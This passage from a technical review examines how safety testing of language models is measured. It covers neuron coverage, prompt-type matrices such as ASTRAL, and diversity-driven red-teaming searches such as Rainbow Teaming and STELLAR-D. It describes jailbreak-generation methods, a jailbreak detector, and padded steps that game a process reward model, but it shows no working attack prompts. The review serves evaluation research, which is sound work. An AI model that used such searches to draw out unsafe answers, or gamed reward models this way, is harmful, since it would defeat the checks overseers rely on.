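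The disagreement is partly about what coverage is for. Chen and colleagues make a good case that the fixed-size studies understate how useful coverage is for choosing the next test. But their argument does not establish that a suite with 90% coverage has found most of the faults, which a tester needs to know when deciding to stop.

In the most recent study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model saw either the corrected code or the buggy code. When it saw corrected code, some coverage measures and the mutation score helped predict which models' tests would catch the bug, even with the number of tests held fixed. Coverage was not a reliable indicator when the model saw buggy code, probably because a test written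 from buggy code can record the bug as the expected behaviour, so the third premise fails. Safety testing of a language model is similar to testing from buggy code, because the tester cannot assume that the model's present behaviour is correct.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network has no branches that correspond to its decisions, so researchers looked for something else to count. A network consists of many units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, for every input. *DeepXplore*, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage:

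neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

If one test gives four neurons the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, the first three neurons have each exceeded a threshold of 0.5 at least once, so coverage is 75%.

*DeepGauge* introduced finer criteria in 2018. One divides each neuron's range of activations on the training data into intervals and counts how many intervals the tests reach. Another counts neurons that the tests push outside that range. Top-k neuron coverage counts neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Top-k pattern coverage counts the different combinations of such neurons across the layers that the tests produce.

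The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A programmer writes a statement for a purpose, and a fault usually sits in particular statements, whereas a neuron typically contributes to many behaviours. Whether a neuron counts as covered also depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report that one set of correctly classified texts covered 97% of the neurons in Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25, but 37% at a threshold of 0.75. There is no reason to prefer either figure as a measure of how much was tested.

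Early studies supported the new criteria by showing that adversarial inputs, altered slightly to cause wrong outputs, raised coverage. But Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage did not reliably expose more defects.

Ren and colleagues explain why the early evidence was misleading by separating the effect of errors from the effect of adding new texts. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. Averaged over criteria and types of model, the misclassified versions raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the correctly classified ones did. On GPT-type models, for example, one of the *DeepGauge* criteria rose by 22.6 points with the misclassified versions and by 21.8 points with the correctly classified ones. Many of these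 small differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 44 of 56 comparisons, it was higher for a varied set of texts than for either of two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. Using coverage to guide the generation of adversarial texts produced only a few percent more of them.

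### Five criteria on four language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied coverage directly to safety. They tested OPT-125M, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B, starting with 1,500 ordinary queries. They then measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 paraphrases of ordinary queries already in the set, or 500 jailbreaks that wrapped harmful requests in attack templates.

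They reasoned that coverage under a good criterion should grow little with paraphrases and a lot with jailbreaks. The table gives coverage growth in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, averaged over the four models. The column for plain harmful requests averages the paper's figures for the individual models.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 jailbreaks |
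|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 6.2% | 15.23% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.50% | 11.3% | 17.37% |
| Top-1 patterns | 33.02% | 24.6% | 32.99% |
| Clusters of similar activations | 24.09% | 23.3% | 45.88% |
| Joint variation of neurons | 2.77% | 1.7% | 44.03% |

Top-1 patterns failed the test because their number mostly reflects the number of queries. The 1,500 ordinary queries produced between 1,474 and 1,500 patterns, depending on the model, so nearly every query added a new one. Another 500 queries raised the total by a third. The plain harmful requests added 370 patterns on both OPT-125M and Llama 2, probably because that set contained duplicates.

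Joint variation separated paraphrases from jailbreaks most sharply on average, but jailbreaks increased it by anywhere from 5% on Llama 2 to 109% on OPT-125M. Zhou and colleagues therefore preferred neuron coverage and top-10 neuron coverage, which were more consistent across models.

The difference between 3.16% and 15.23% shows that jailbreaks activate neurons that ordinary queries leave below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues used this to build a detector that distinguished jailbreaks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. A company could use it to flag suspicious queries or decide which tests to run first.

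Zhou and colleagues measured the coverage figures above at the last token of the query, before the model had written any of its answer, so the figures would be the same whether the model went on to refuse or comply. They therefore don't show whether testing is adequate. Safety training does not explain the growth in coverage, because Pythia 12B has none and its neuron coverage still grew by 24% with jailbreaks, compared with 19% for Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in models without safety training, the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreaks may be responsible. A set of long, strangely formatted but harmless prompts would have tested this explanation, and the control used by Ren and colleagues is a reason to expect that much of the growth comes from novelty.

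Zhou and colleagues also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries instead of adding to them, which kept the total at 1,500. Averaged over the four models, neuron coverage in the attention layers rose by 10.7% when the replacements were jailbreaks, fell by 4.0% when they were paraphrases, and barely changed (−0.1%) when they were plain harmful requests. By this measure, a set with 500 harmful requests is no more thorough than one with none, although a safety tester would consider it far more relevant.

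Adequacy also requires a meaningful maximum. Full branch coverage means the tests have taken every branch in the program, whereas full neuron coverage would mean every neuron had exceeded a threshold, which Zhou and colleagues had to set anywhere from 0.1 to 50 depending on the model. To test whether coverage indicates adequacy, a tester could apply Inozemtseva and Holmes's design to prompts by drawing many sets of the same size, measuring the coverage of each, and checking whether the sets with higher coverage provoke more kinds of unsafe answer.

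### ASTRAL: covering kinds of prompt

Black-box criteria avoid the model's internals and list kinds of input instead. ASTRAL, the safety-testing tool that served as a baseline for STELLAR, uses a matrix with three dimensions. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, chose the following values:

- 14 topics, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm
- 6 writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions
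- 5 persuasion techniques: evidence, expert endorsement, endorsement by an authority, logical appeal and misrepresentation

This gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations. GPT-3.5 writes three prompts for each, making 1,260 tests, and a second GPT-3.5 instance judges the answers. The aim is to balance the tests, because existing safety datasets contain many prompts on some topics and few on others, and most of their prompts are plain questions or commands.

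Ugarte and colleagues compared three versions of ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, 90 per topic. On five of the seven models, at least two versions found more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts did. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found 22% and 31% more. Letting the generator search recent news barely changed the total across all models (1,126 failures versus 1,121), but it raised the count on Llama 2, the oldest model, from 21 to 54.

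The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. ASTRAL's generator was given 20 prompts per topic that had already drawn unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, whereas the baseline prompts were a random sample. All three versions also used the full matrix, so comparing them does not measure what the matrix contributes. Each version ran only once per model. The paper calls the benefit of varied prompts a conjecture. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), which applied the tool to a model before its release, still presents it as a hypothesis.

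The results indicate which dimensions matter. Role-play was the most effective style on four or five of the seven models, depending on the version, followed by technical terms. No persuasion technique stood out. If persuasion makes no difference, the matrix is effectively 84 combinations of topic and style with 15 prompts each. Its coverage would be 100% either way, because the coverage figure gives every listed dimension equal weight.

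Full coverage of the matrix is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the prompts in one cell have an average failure rate of 1%. Three independent prompts, each answered once, have a 3% chance of exposing a failure there. ASTRAL would count the cell as covered and, 97% of the time, report it as safe. The second premise of the adequacy argument fails here because testing a faulty cell usually doesn't expose a failure.

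### T-wise combinations

A full matrix soon becomes too large to test in full. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with five values each, which have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, running them all would take more than 20 days.

T-wise testing reduces the number. It requires that for every choice of t features, each combination of their values occurs in at least one test. With t = 2, four tests are enough for three features that have two values each:

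| Test | Style | Tone | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | Polite | Correct |
| 2 | Question | Blunt | Misspelt |
| 3 | Role-play | Polite | Misspelt |
| 4 | Role-play | Blunt | Correct |

The four tests cover every pair of values, such as role-play with misspelling, whereas testing every combination would take eight. For ASTRAL's three dimensions, pairwise testing needs 84 combinations instead of 420. This approach assumes that failures depend on at most t features. If a model fails only when a request combines role-play, politeness and correct spelling, none of the four tests above will find the failure.

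In the safety tests by Sorokin and colleagues, ASTRAL found more failures than both 4-wise testing and random search on only two of the six models. On the other four, these baselines were largely comparable, and Sorokin and colleagues conclude that coverage brought limited benefit. On all six models, the failures ASTRAL found also fell into fewer clusters of similar failures than those found by random search.

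This comparison is also confounded, because ASTRAL kept its original features and ran without web search, while the other two methods used a larger feature set that included politeness and deliberate errors. A difference in results might therefore reflect the features rather than the matrix. The comparison between 4-wise testing and random search is cleaner because both used the larger set.

A calculation suggests why 4-wise testing brought so little. In the example with five values per feature, a given combination of four values appears in a random test with probability 1/5⁴ = 1/625. A run of 1,000 random tests therefore includes it with probability

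1 − (1 − 1/625)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

For a given combination of three values, the figure is above 99.9%. Random search therefore reaches most of the same combinations without targeting them. T-wise testing helps most when tests are so expensive that a tester can run only a few dozen, which is common for physical systems but unusual for prompts.

### Newer criteria: instructions and learned features

Two more recent criteria measure something closer to meaning. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of a prompt is covered by the tests for the code a language model wrote from it, without looking at the code. With sets of three tests, going from zero to full prompt coverage raised the probability of detecting a fault by 7 to 9 percentage points. The effect disappeared with larger sets, which usually found the fault whatever their coverage.

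A coverage criterion based on written requirements can catch omissions in a program. For example, a museum's written instructions would mention the discount for visitors over 65 even if the programmer forgot it. A safety tester could take a company's written policy for its model and count which rules the tests exercise. The method has not yet been used this way, and doing so would be harder because a rule such as "do not help with fraud" covers an unlimited range of requests, while tests of generated code have definite right answers.

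The other idea is to replace neurons with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city. Coverage would be the share of features that at least one test activates. Testers could then use an uncovered feature to decide what kind of prompt to try next, which they usually can't do with an uncovered neuron.

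*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage of this kind for the features relevant to a task, but uses it to choose varied training data, not to judge whether testing is complete. A tester who adopted it would need evidence that prompt sets with higher feature coverage reveal more unsafe behaviour.

Feature coverage also has a weakness that matters especially for rare failures. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably when the concept is absent or extremely rare in the activations used for training. If a model has an internal state that leads to unsafe answers but occurs on one prompt in a million, the autoencoder may never learn a feature for it. A set of tests could then activate every feature on the list and still miss that state, just as the three tests of the ticket function missed the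 forgotten discount.

### The third premise

Testers can measure coverage on a language model in many ways, so the third premise is literally true. To decide when to stop, however, they need a measure that is connected with the failures that remain. For ordinary code, this connection is disputed and seems to depend on the program and the setting. For language models, the best-controlled study of neuron coverage found that it responds to novelty far more than to errors, and the matrix of prompt types gave no consistent advantage over random search.

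Coverage of prompt types is worth recording because gaps in it, like low branch coverage, show what the tests left out. A safety report might include no role-play prompts, for example, or only prompts in English. But testing every combination of prompt types without finding a failure doesn't justify ending the search. To decide when to stop, a tester needs an estimate of the failures that remain unseen, which has to come from the test results rather than from coverage.

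## Diversity: finding many kinds of failure

Diversity measures how much the failures differ from one another, while coverage measures how much of a fixed list the tests exercised, whatever they found. A tester could cover every combination of topic and style and find 50 failures that all come from one fault, such as the model ignoring the last part of a long request. Another tester might cover a tenth of the combinations and find five unrelated faults, which would be more useful to the developers.

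*A Survey of the Metrics, Uses, and Subjects of Diversity-Based Techniques* (2023) reports that studies of ordinary software have commonly found more diverse test suites to be more likely to trigger failures. Failures are often easy to find in language models, so recent work focuses mainly on how varied those failures are.

### Why a search for the best score repeats itself

Tournament selection at first roughly doubles the best input's share of the population each generation. With selection alone, one input would fill a population of 20 after about six generations. Mutation adds variety, but it mostly produces close variants of the same ancestor. A search that has found one kind of failure also tends to stay there, because a reworded copy scores as well as a new kind of failure and is much easier to reach.

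Testers first met this problem in ordinary software. *Measuring and Maintaining Population Diversity in Search-Based Unit Test Generation* (2020) describes how genetic algorithms often lose diversity and converge too early, which reduces code coverage. *Does Diversity Improve the Test Suite Generation for Mobile Applications?* (2019) found that searches by Sapienz, a tool for testing Android apps, lacked diversity, and added four mechanisms to counter this.

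### One objective per branch

Many-objective search gives every branch of a program its own objective. The older whole-suite method adds up the distances to all branches, which can hide a useful test. Suppose two branches are still uncovered. The table gives each test's distance from them.

| Test | Distance to branch 1 | Distance to branch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
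| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Test C ranks last by the sum, although it is by far the closest to branch 2. MOSA, an algorithm summarised in *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (2019), gives the best rank to the closest test for each uncovered branch, so it keeps A and C. Once a branch is covered, MOSA stops giving preference to the test closest to it, and the search moves on to other branches. *Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem* (Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, 2018) refined the method by selecting targets dynamically, so that a branch becomes a target only after the tests have covered the branches that lead to it.

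This remedy needs a list of targets. In conventional software testing, the list comes from the program's code, but a tester of language models has to write it, for example as categories of unsafe request, or do without one.

### Novelty search

Novelty search needs no list. It keeps an archive of earlier inputs and rewards each new input for its distance from the nearest one in the archive:

novelty(x) = min d(x, a), over all a in the archive

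Pure novelty search ignores how close an input is to failure. This helps it cross plateaus, but it can also use up its test budget on strange inputs that the system handles correctly. The result depends heavily on the distance d. If d compares the wording of prompts, a known failure scores as novel once it has been reworded enough.

### Keeping the best input in each cell

Quality-diversity search looks for inputs that are close to failure and different from one another. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), sorts inputs into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell.

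For example, an assistant that recommends restaurants could be tested on a grid with two harmless features. A request is either direct ("Find a café") or indirect ("I could use a coffee"), and it contains one, two or three conditions, such as a price limit, so the grid has six cells. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a failure.

| Test | Cell | Score | What the algorithm does |
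|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, two conditions | 0.10 | Stores it, because the cell is empty |
| 2 | Indirect, two conditions | 0.40 | Stores it |
| 3 | Indirect, two conditions | 0.50 | Replaces test 2 |
| 4 | Indirect, two conditions | 0.45 | Discards it |
| 5 | Direct, three conditions | 0.30 | Stores it |
| 6 | Direct, one condition | 0.05 | Stores it |

To make each new test, the algorithm picks a stored input at random, mutates it, and places the result in its cell. After six tests, the archive holds tests 1, 3, 5 and 6. A search that kept the four highest-scoring tests would hold tests 2 to 5, three of which are indirect requests with two conditions. MAP-Elites keeps test 6 despite its low score because mutating it may lead to a failure in another cell.

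The tests visited four of the six cells but found failures in only two. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, insist on reporting these numbers separately, as visited and exploited cells. They also prove that the share of cells a developer has found and repaired puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining cell can be. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, they "repaired" every cell the search had reached, 96% of the total, and the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

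A guarantee about the worst case needs an assumption about smoothness. Suppose that severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, that every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and that no tested attack has a severity above ε. Then no attack can be worse than

ε + L × r

With ε = 0.05, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the limit is 0.25. Nobody knows L for prompts, and it may be very large, since changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer.

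### Rainbow Teaming

The idea reached language models with Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid had ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, so a full archive contained 100 prompts. Each iteration worked as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random.
2. Pick a different cell for its offspring, with a preference for cells where the current prompt is weak.
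3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new category and then for the new style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send it to the system under test.
6. Have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep the prompt with the less safe answer.

The judge compared pairs of answers because once a prompt gets the top score on a fixed scale, no later prompt can beat it. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small, older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

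The comparison with two reduced versions of the method has more lasting value. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated prompts only within their own cell. Both did worse than the full method on Llama 2 7B, which supports the idea that a successful prompt in one cell is a useful starting point for another.

The grid also has a weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues chose each cell before rewriting the prompt and did not use a classifier to check where the new prompt belonged, so a filled cell records only what the rewriting model was asked to produce. One of their two evaluations checks whether the answer violates the intended risk category, but there is no similar check for style. Later tools kept the design, and *T-MAP* (2026) applies a grid of risk categories and attack styles to agents that use tools.

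### Maps of failure regions

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps where models fail on a much finer grid. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority the speaker claims. Each axis has 25 steps, giving 625 cells, and a language model scores each prompt on both axes. Two judges score the answer in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score becomes the prompt's fitness. Every method had 15,000 queries per model.

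| Model | Cells filled | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 370 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues call the cells above 0.5 distinct "vulnerability niches". But neighbouring cells differ by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model's ratings are unlikely to be that precise. They also describe the whole map of Llama 3 8B as one large basin, which is hard to reconcile with 370 distinct weaknesses. The grid can also hide differences. Two prompts with the same framing share a cell even if one concerns fraud and the other privacy, and the archive keeps only one of them.

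Random sampling filled 33 cells on Llama 3 8B, and 30 of them (91%) scored above 0.5, compared with 94% of the cells MAP-Elites filled. A filled cell was therefore about as likely to contain a failure with either method, but random sampling filled far fewer cells. Half of the mutations in MAP-Elites deliberately shift a prompt along one of the axes, so its lead in filled cells is partly due to its design. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attack called PAIR, in which one model repeatedly refines its prompts against another, filled more cells than MAP-Elites (63%) but found only half as many above 0.5 (73).

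The ceiling of 0.50 for GPT-5 Mini may come from the scoring. The settings give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities. If the score is a simple average of the two, an answer that both judges vote "safe" can't score above 0.50, however high the probabilities are. The ceiling would then mean that the judges never voted "unsafe". That would still be a good result for the model, but the ceiling would not be a property of the model's landscape.

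The maps also vary between runs. In a smaller experiment with three runs of 3,000 queries each, the number of cells above 0.5 on Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128, with a standard deviation of 84. An empty or pale area on a single map is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe there.

### STELLAR-D: a reward for distance

Sorokin and colleagues took a different route in their follow-up to STELLAR, published in September 2026. Plain STELLAR concentrates on the regions where it has found most failures. The new version, STELLAR-D, adds three mechanisms:

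- An archive stores failing tests. A new failure enters only if its embedding is more than 0.2 away from those already there.
- An additional fitness score rewards each test for its distance from the nearest failure in the archive.
- In every generation, newly sampled tests replace some of the worst-scoring tests in the population, which are usually ones that did not fail.

STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random. A variant called STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and inserts the one furthest from the archive.

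The algorithm keeps tests that no other test beats on every score, so the distance reward can lead it to keep an unusual prompt that gets a perfectly safe answer. Suppose one prompt has a safety score of 0.1 (nearly unsafe) and a distance of 0.25, and another has a safety score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6. Neither beats the other on both scores, so the search may keep both and use some of its test runs on variations of the harmless one.

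Sorokin and colleagues compared the methods in 18 configurations, each pairing one of five systems with a language model. Six runs per method at about 900 tests each would total roughly 520,000 tests, but they report a million or more and do not explain the difference. The table gives results from the safety study, with failure counts averaged per run.

| Method | Failures, GPT-4o | Cluster coverage, GPT-4o | Cluster coverage, six models | Entropy, six models |
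|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain STELLAR | 216 | 58% | 50% | 75% |
| STELLAR-D | 96 | 74% | 60% | 83% |
| STELLAR-DS | 114 | 69% | 58% | 83% |
| Random search | 77 | 76% | 65% | 87% |

On GPT-4o, the diversity mechanisms roughly halved the number of failures, from an average of 216 (standard deviation 17) to 96 (standard deviation 9), with six runs each. Sorokin and colleagues report no significant difference between plain and diversified search in the safety study, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures, since the two sets of runs should hardly overlap.

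Random search found the most varied failures in the safety study. It samples the feature space evenly, so the failures it finds are spread as widely as the failures in that space, while selection narrows the spread. The diversity mechanisms recovered part of the variety that selection had removed.

STELLAR-DS did better on the open-source navigation assistant, where it covered 86% of clusters, compared with 82% for random search and 75% for plain STELLAR. With GPT-5 as the assistant's language model, STELLAR-DS found 116 failures per run, about twice as many as random search (56) but fewer than plain STELLAR (209).

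On BMW's industrial car-control prototype, guidance significantly increased the number of failures found only with GPT-4o, and even then the two diversified versions found 293 and 278 failures, compared with 281 for random search. Average cluster coverage was 95% or 96% for every method. Coverage this high leaves little room for differences between methods, and it may mean that the clustering produced only a few broad groups.

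### What cluster coverage measures

To compute cluster coverage, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, converted each prompt and its answer into a single embedding, and clustered the embeddings. A method's cluster coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one of its failures. The clusters come from the failures themselves, whereas coverage criteria for code or neurons use a list of items fixed in advance. A kind of failure that no method found has no cluster, so a method can reach 100% coverage without finding every kind of failure.

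Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread. If pᵢ is the share of failures in cluster i and there are K clusters, then

normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

Ten failures split 7, 1, 1, 1 over four clusters have an entropy of 0.68. An even split gives 1.

A method that finds more failures would usually reach more clusters for that reason alone, so Sorokin and colleagues compared equal-sized samples. For each configuration and run, they took the failure count of the method with the fewest failures, drew that many at random from each method's failures, and averaged the results over 20 draws. The figures therefore measure how widely a method's failures spread across clusters at equal sample size, not how many kinds of failure it found in total.

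The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine 12 clusters and these results:

- Guided search finds 200 failures, 155 in one cluster and 5 in each of nine others, so it reaches 10 clusters.
- Random search finds 20 failures in 8 clusters.

A random sample of 20 failures from guided search covers only 4.7 clusters on average. The published measure would be 39% for guided search and 67% for random search, even though guided search found two more kinds of failure.

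Something similar could be true of GPT-4o. The equal-sized samples there contained at most about 70 to 80 failures, so they left out roughly two-thirds of the 216 that plain STELLAR found. Across all 216, plain STELLAR may cover more or fewer clusters in total than random search does. Plotting the number of clusters reached against the number of failures found would show both this total and the spread per failure. Spread per failure matters to developers who must read every failure, but testers who can sort failures automatically care more about the total.

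### Groups that form during the search

A grid can miss kinds of failure that its designers didn't think of. Speciation avoids this by grouping similar prompts into species during the search and choosing parents within each species. Shelar and Desell built ToxSearch-S this way and compared it with RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, using the 50 most toxic prompts from each run.

Whether RainbowPlus or ToxSearch-S produced more diverse prompts depended on the measure. RainbowPlus's prompts were farther apart on average, while ToxSearch-S's formed more clusters. The clustering algorithm needs at least three prompts close together to form a cluster and treats isolated prompts as noise. Fifty prompts that were all very different would therefore be far apart on average but form no clusters, so a high cluster count is a doubtful sign of diversity here.

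In a later study from November 2026, Shelar and Desell varied how the search groups prompts into species. They measured prompt similarity either with embeddings or with a model that estimates whether one text implies the other (entailment). They also used two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best prompt. Under the density rule, closeness to other members can be enough, so a chain of similar prompts can link two that have little in common.

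They first tried the density rule on 3,139 stored prompts. With embeddings it produced 167 species, and 1.7% of the members were off-topic. With entailment it produced 10 species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 81% of the members were off-topic. They then ran each version of the search ten times with 2,000 tests per run.

| Similarity and grouping rule | Species (median) | Average score of the 50 best prompts (median) |
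|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment, density | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

The version with two species scored as well as the one with 55, though scores varied so much between runs that the advantage of the density rule is uncertain. In every version, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on. Versions with more species did not consistently have more diverse best prompts, so a large number of species is not evidence of diverse failures.

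The two equal scores came from very different sets of prompts. With embeddings and the density rule, 21 species had a best prompt scoring above 0.9, and these prompts covered 20 topics. With entailment, the search left 70 prompts scoring above 0.9 outside any species. They covered only seven topics, and 34 of them belonged to the same starting prompt.

### Do clusters match causes?

The low off-topic share suggests that embeddings group prompts by topic fairly well. But failures on one topic can have different causes, and one cause can produce failures on many topics. Shelar and Desell point out that a difference between two texts doesn't show that the model behaves differently on them.

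The car-control prototype shows both problems. It refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it took the slang for a threat. A request to kill the reading light might fail for the same reason, yet an embedding could place it with other requests about lights. The prototype also tended to leave a device off when the driver didn't say "on" or "off", as in "turn the headlights", and it often ignored part of a long request. Both faults can leave the headlights off after similar requests, so clustering by text could easily merge them.

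Sorokin and colleagues had an expert from BMW read 20 tests in each cluster of failures from this prototype with GPT-5. The expert considered all the failures realistic but recommended merging related clusters, which left six types. At least in this case, there were more clusters than kinds of failure. The six types describe symptoms, such as "partially ignored requests", and one symptom may have several causes.

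In ordinary software, two failures have the same cause if one repair removes both. Shihab and Afrin's experiment comes close to this test. They studied a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution, and searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its overall score. Adding confident but empty "verification" steps produced 44 such cases when the overall score was the average of the step scores. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, then adding m steps with an average of u changes the overall score by

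m/(k + m) × (u − r)

Four extra steps scoring 0.9 raise the average score of a four-step solution from 0.7 to 0.8. Shihab and Afrin then replaced the average with the lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise, and the search found only one case. Nearly all of the 44 cases therefore seem to have had the same cause, although they involved different problems and different amounts of padding.

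A tester with a feature-based tool could do something similar for prompts. For each failure, they would reset one feature at a time to a neutral value, for example by removing the slang, and check whether the failure disappears. Failures that depend on the same features would go into one group, whatever their wording. With eight features and five answers per variation, this takes 40 queries per failure. Sorting 100 failures would take 4,000 queries, about as many as four or five runs of STELLAR. The groups would still describe only triggers in the prompt, and two failures that depend on slang may have different causes inside the model.

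## Overfitting: when a found failure does not hold beyond the search

A statistical model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A search for failures can overfit too, because it keeps the inputs that scored best under particular conditions, such as one judge and one sampled answer. The fourth premise of the argument for transfer is that these failures also hold under other conditions. Five problems are called overfitting, and each needs its own test.

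| Overfitted to | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The current program | The test treats present behaviour as correct, bugs included | Run it on a corrected version, or compare it with an independent requirement |
| The judge | The answer is harmless, but the judge misreads it | Ask a different judge or a person |
| One lucky sample | The prompt fails once and hardly ever again | Sample new answers to the same prompt |
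| One model version | The failure disappears on the next version or on other models | Run the prompt on those models, and again on the original |
| The failures that prompted a repair | The repaired system handles those inputs but not similar ones | Try failures kept out of the repair, then search again |

### Tests that record present behaviour

*1600 faults in 100 projects* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2015) describes two purposes for generated unit tests, which check a single function or class. Some tests look for violations of rules a tool can check by itself, such as undeclared exceptions, while others cover the code and leave a developer to add the expected results. To save the developer this work, EvoSuite and similar tools run the program and write its output into the test as an assertion of what the output should be.

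The museum ticket function from the discussion of coverage halves the price for visitors under 18. If the programmer typed `age <= 18` instead of `age < 18`, a tool that tries age 18 would see a price of 5 and write:

```
assert ticket_price(18) == 5
```

This test passes while the bug is there and fails once someone fixes the bug. It can still help developers catch unintended changes, but it can't reveal the bug it records.

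Language models also write tests that treat a program's faulty behaviour as correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test "misguided" if it passes on the buggy version of a program and fails on the corrected one. Most generated tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the corrected code, so they missed the bug but did not require the buggy behaviour. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, nonetheless lists oracle correctness among the central challenges, because assertions can match a program's faulty behaviour.

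In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) ran three test-generation tools on 357 real faults from open-source Java programs. Each tool generated tests from the corrected version of a program, and the researchers then ran them on the faulty version. Together the tools caught 55.7% of the faults, but only 19.9% of the individual test suites caught a fault. One of the tools, EvoSuite, found 145 faults in at least one of its ten runs but only 38 in all ten.

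The tools generated tests from corrected code, so their assertions recorded correct behaviour. The 55.7% therefore measures how well generated tests protect a working program against later mistakes. If the code already contains the bug when the tool runs, the assertions will record the faulty behaviour as correct, and only something like a crash can reveal the bug.

Later results vary with the setting. In *Detecting Real Faults in the Gson Library Through Search-Based Unit Test Generation*, Gay found that EvoSuite's tests caught 7 of 16 real faults in a Java library. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a language model given extra context from the project caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, and human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the model because the study concerns tests written when a developer fixes a bug, while the human tests were general-purpose. *How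 effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined faults in code written by language models. Test suites caught at most about 30% of them, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour; a test can reach a fault and still miss it if it expects the wrong output.

A company would repeat this mistake if it saved its model's current answers and required the next version to match them. The test would pass an unsafe answer that matched the saved one and fail a safer answer that didn't. Prompt searches mostly avoid this problem because they use a judge to identify failures instead of comparing answers with the model's earlier ones. But a judge may share the tendencies of the model it judges, especially if both come from the same developer, as when GPT-4o-mini judges GPT-4o.

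### Failures that exist only for the judge

An answer can get a high score because it is unsafe or because the judge scored it wrongly, and a search selects for both. If the judge reliably gives high scores to safe answers written in a certain style, the search will generate more prompts that produce that style. The judge is therefore likely to be wrong more often about the answers a search finds than about ordinary ones.

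When failures are rare, a larger share of a judge's flags are wrong, even if the search is unguided. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones. On a benchmark where half the answers are unsafe, 98% of the flagged answers are unsafe. But if only 100 of 100,000 answers are unsafe, the judge flags 90 of them along with 1,998 safe answers, so about 4% of its flags are correct.

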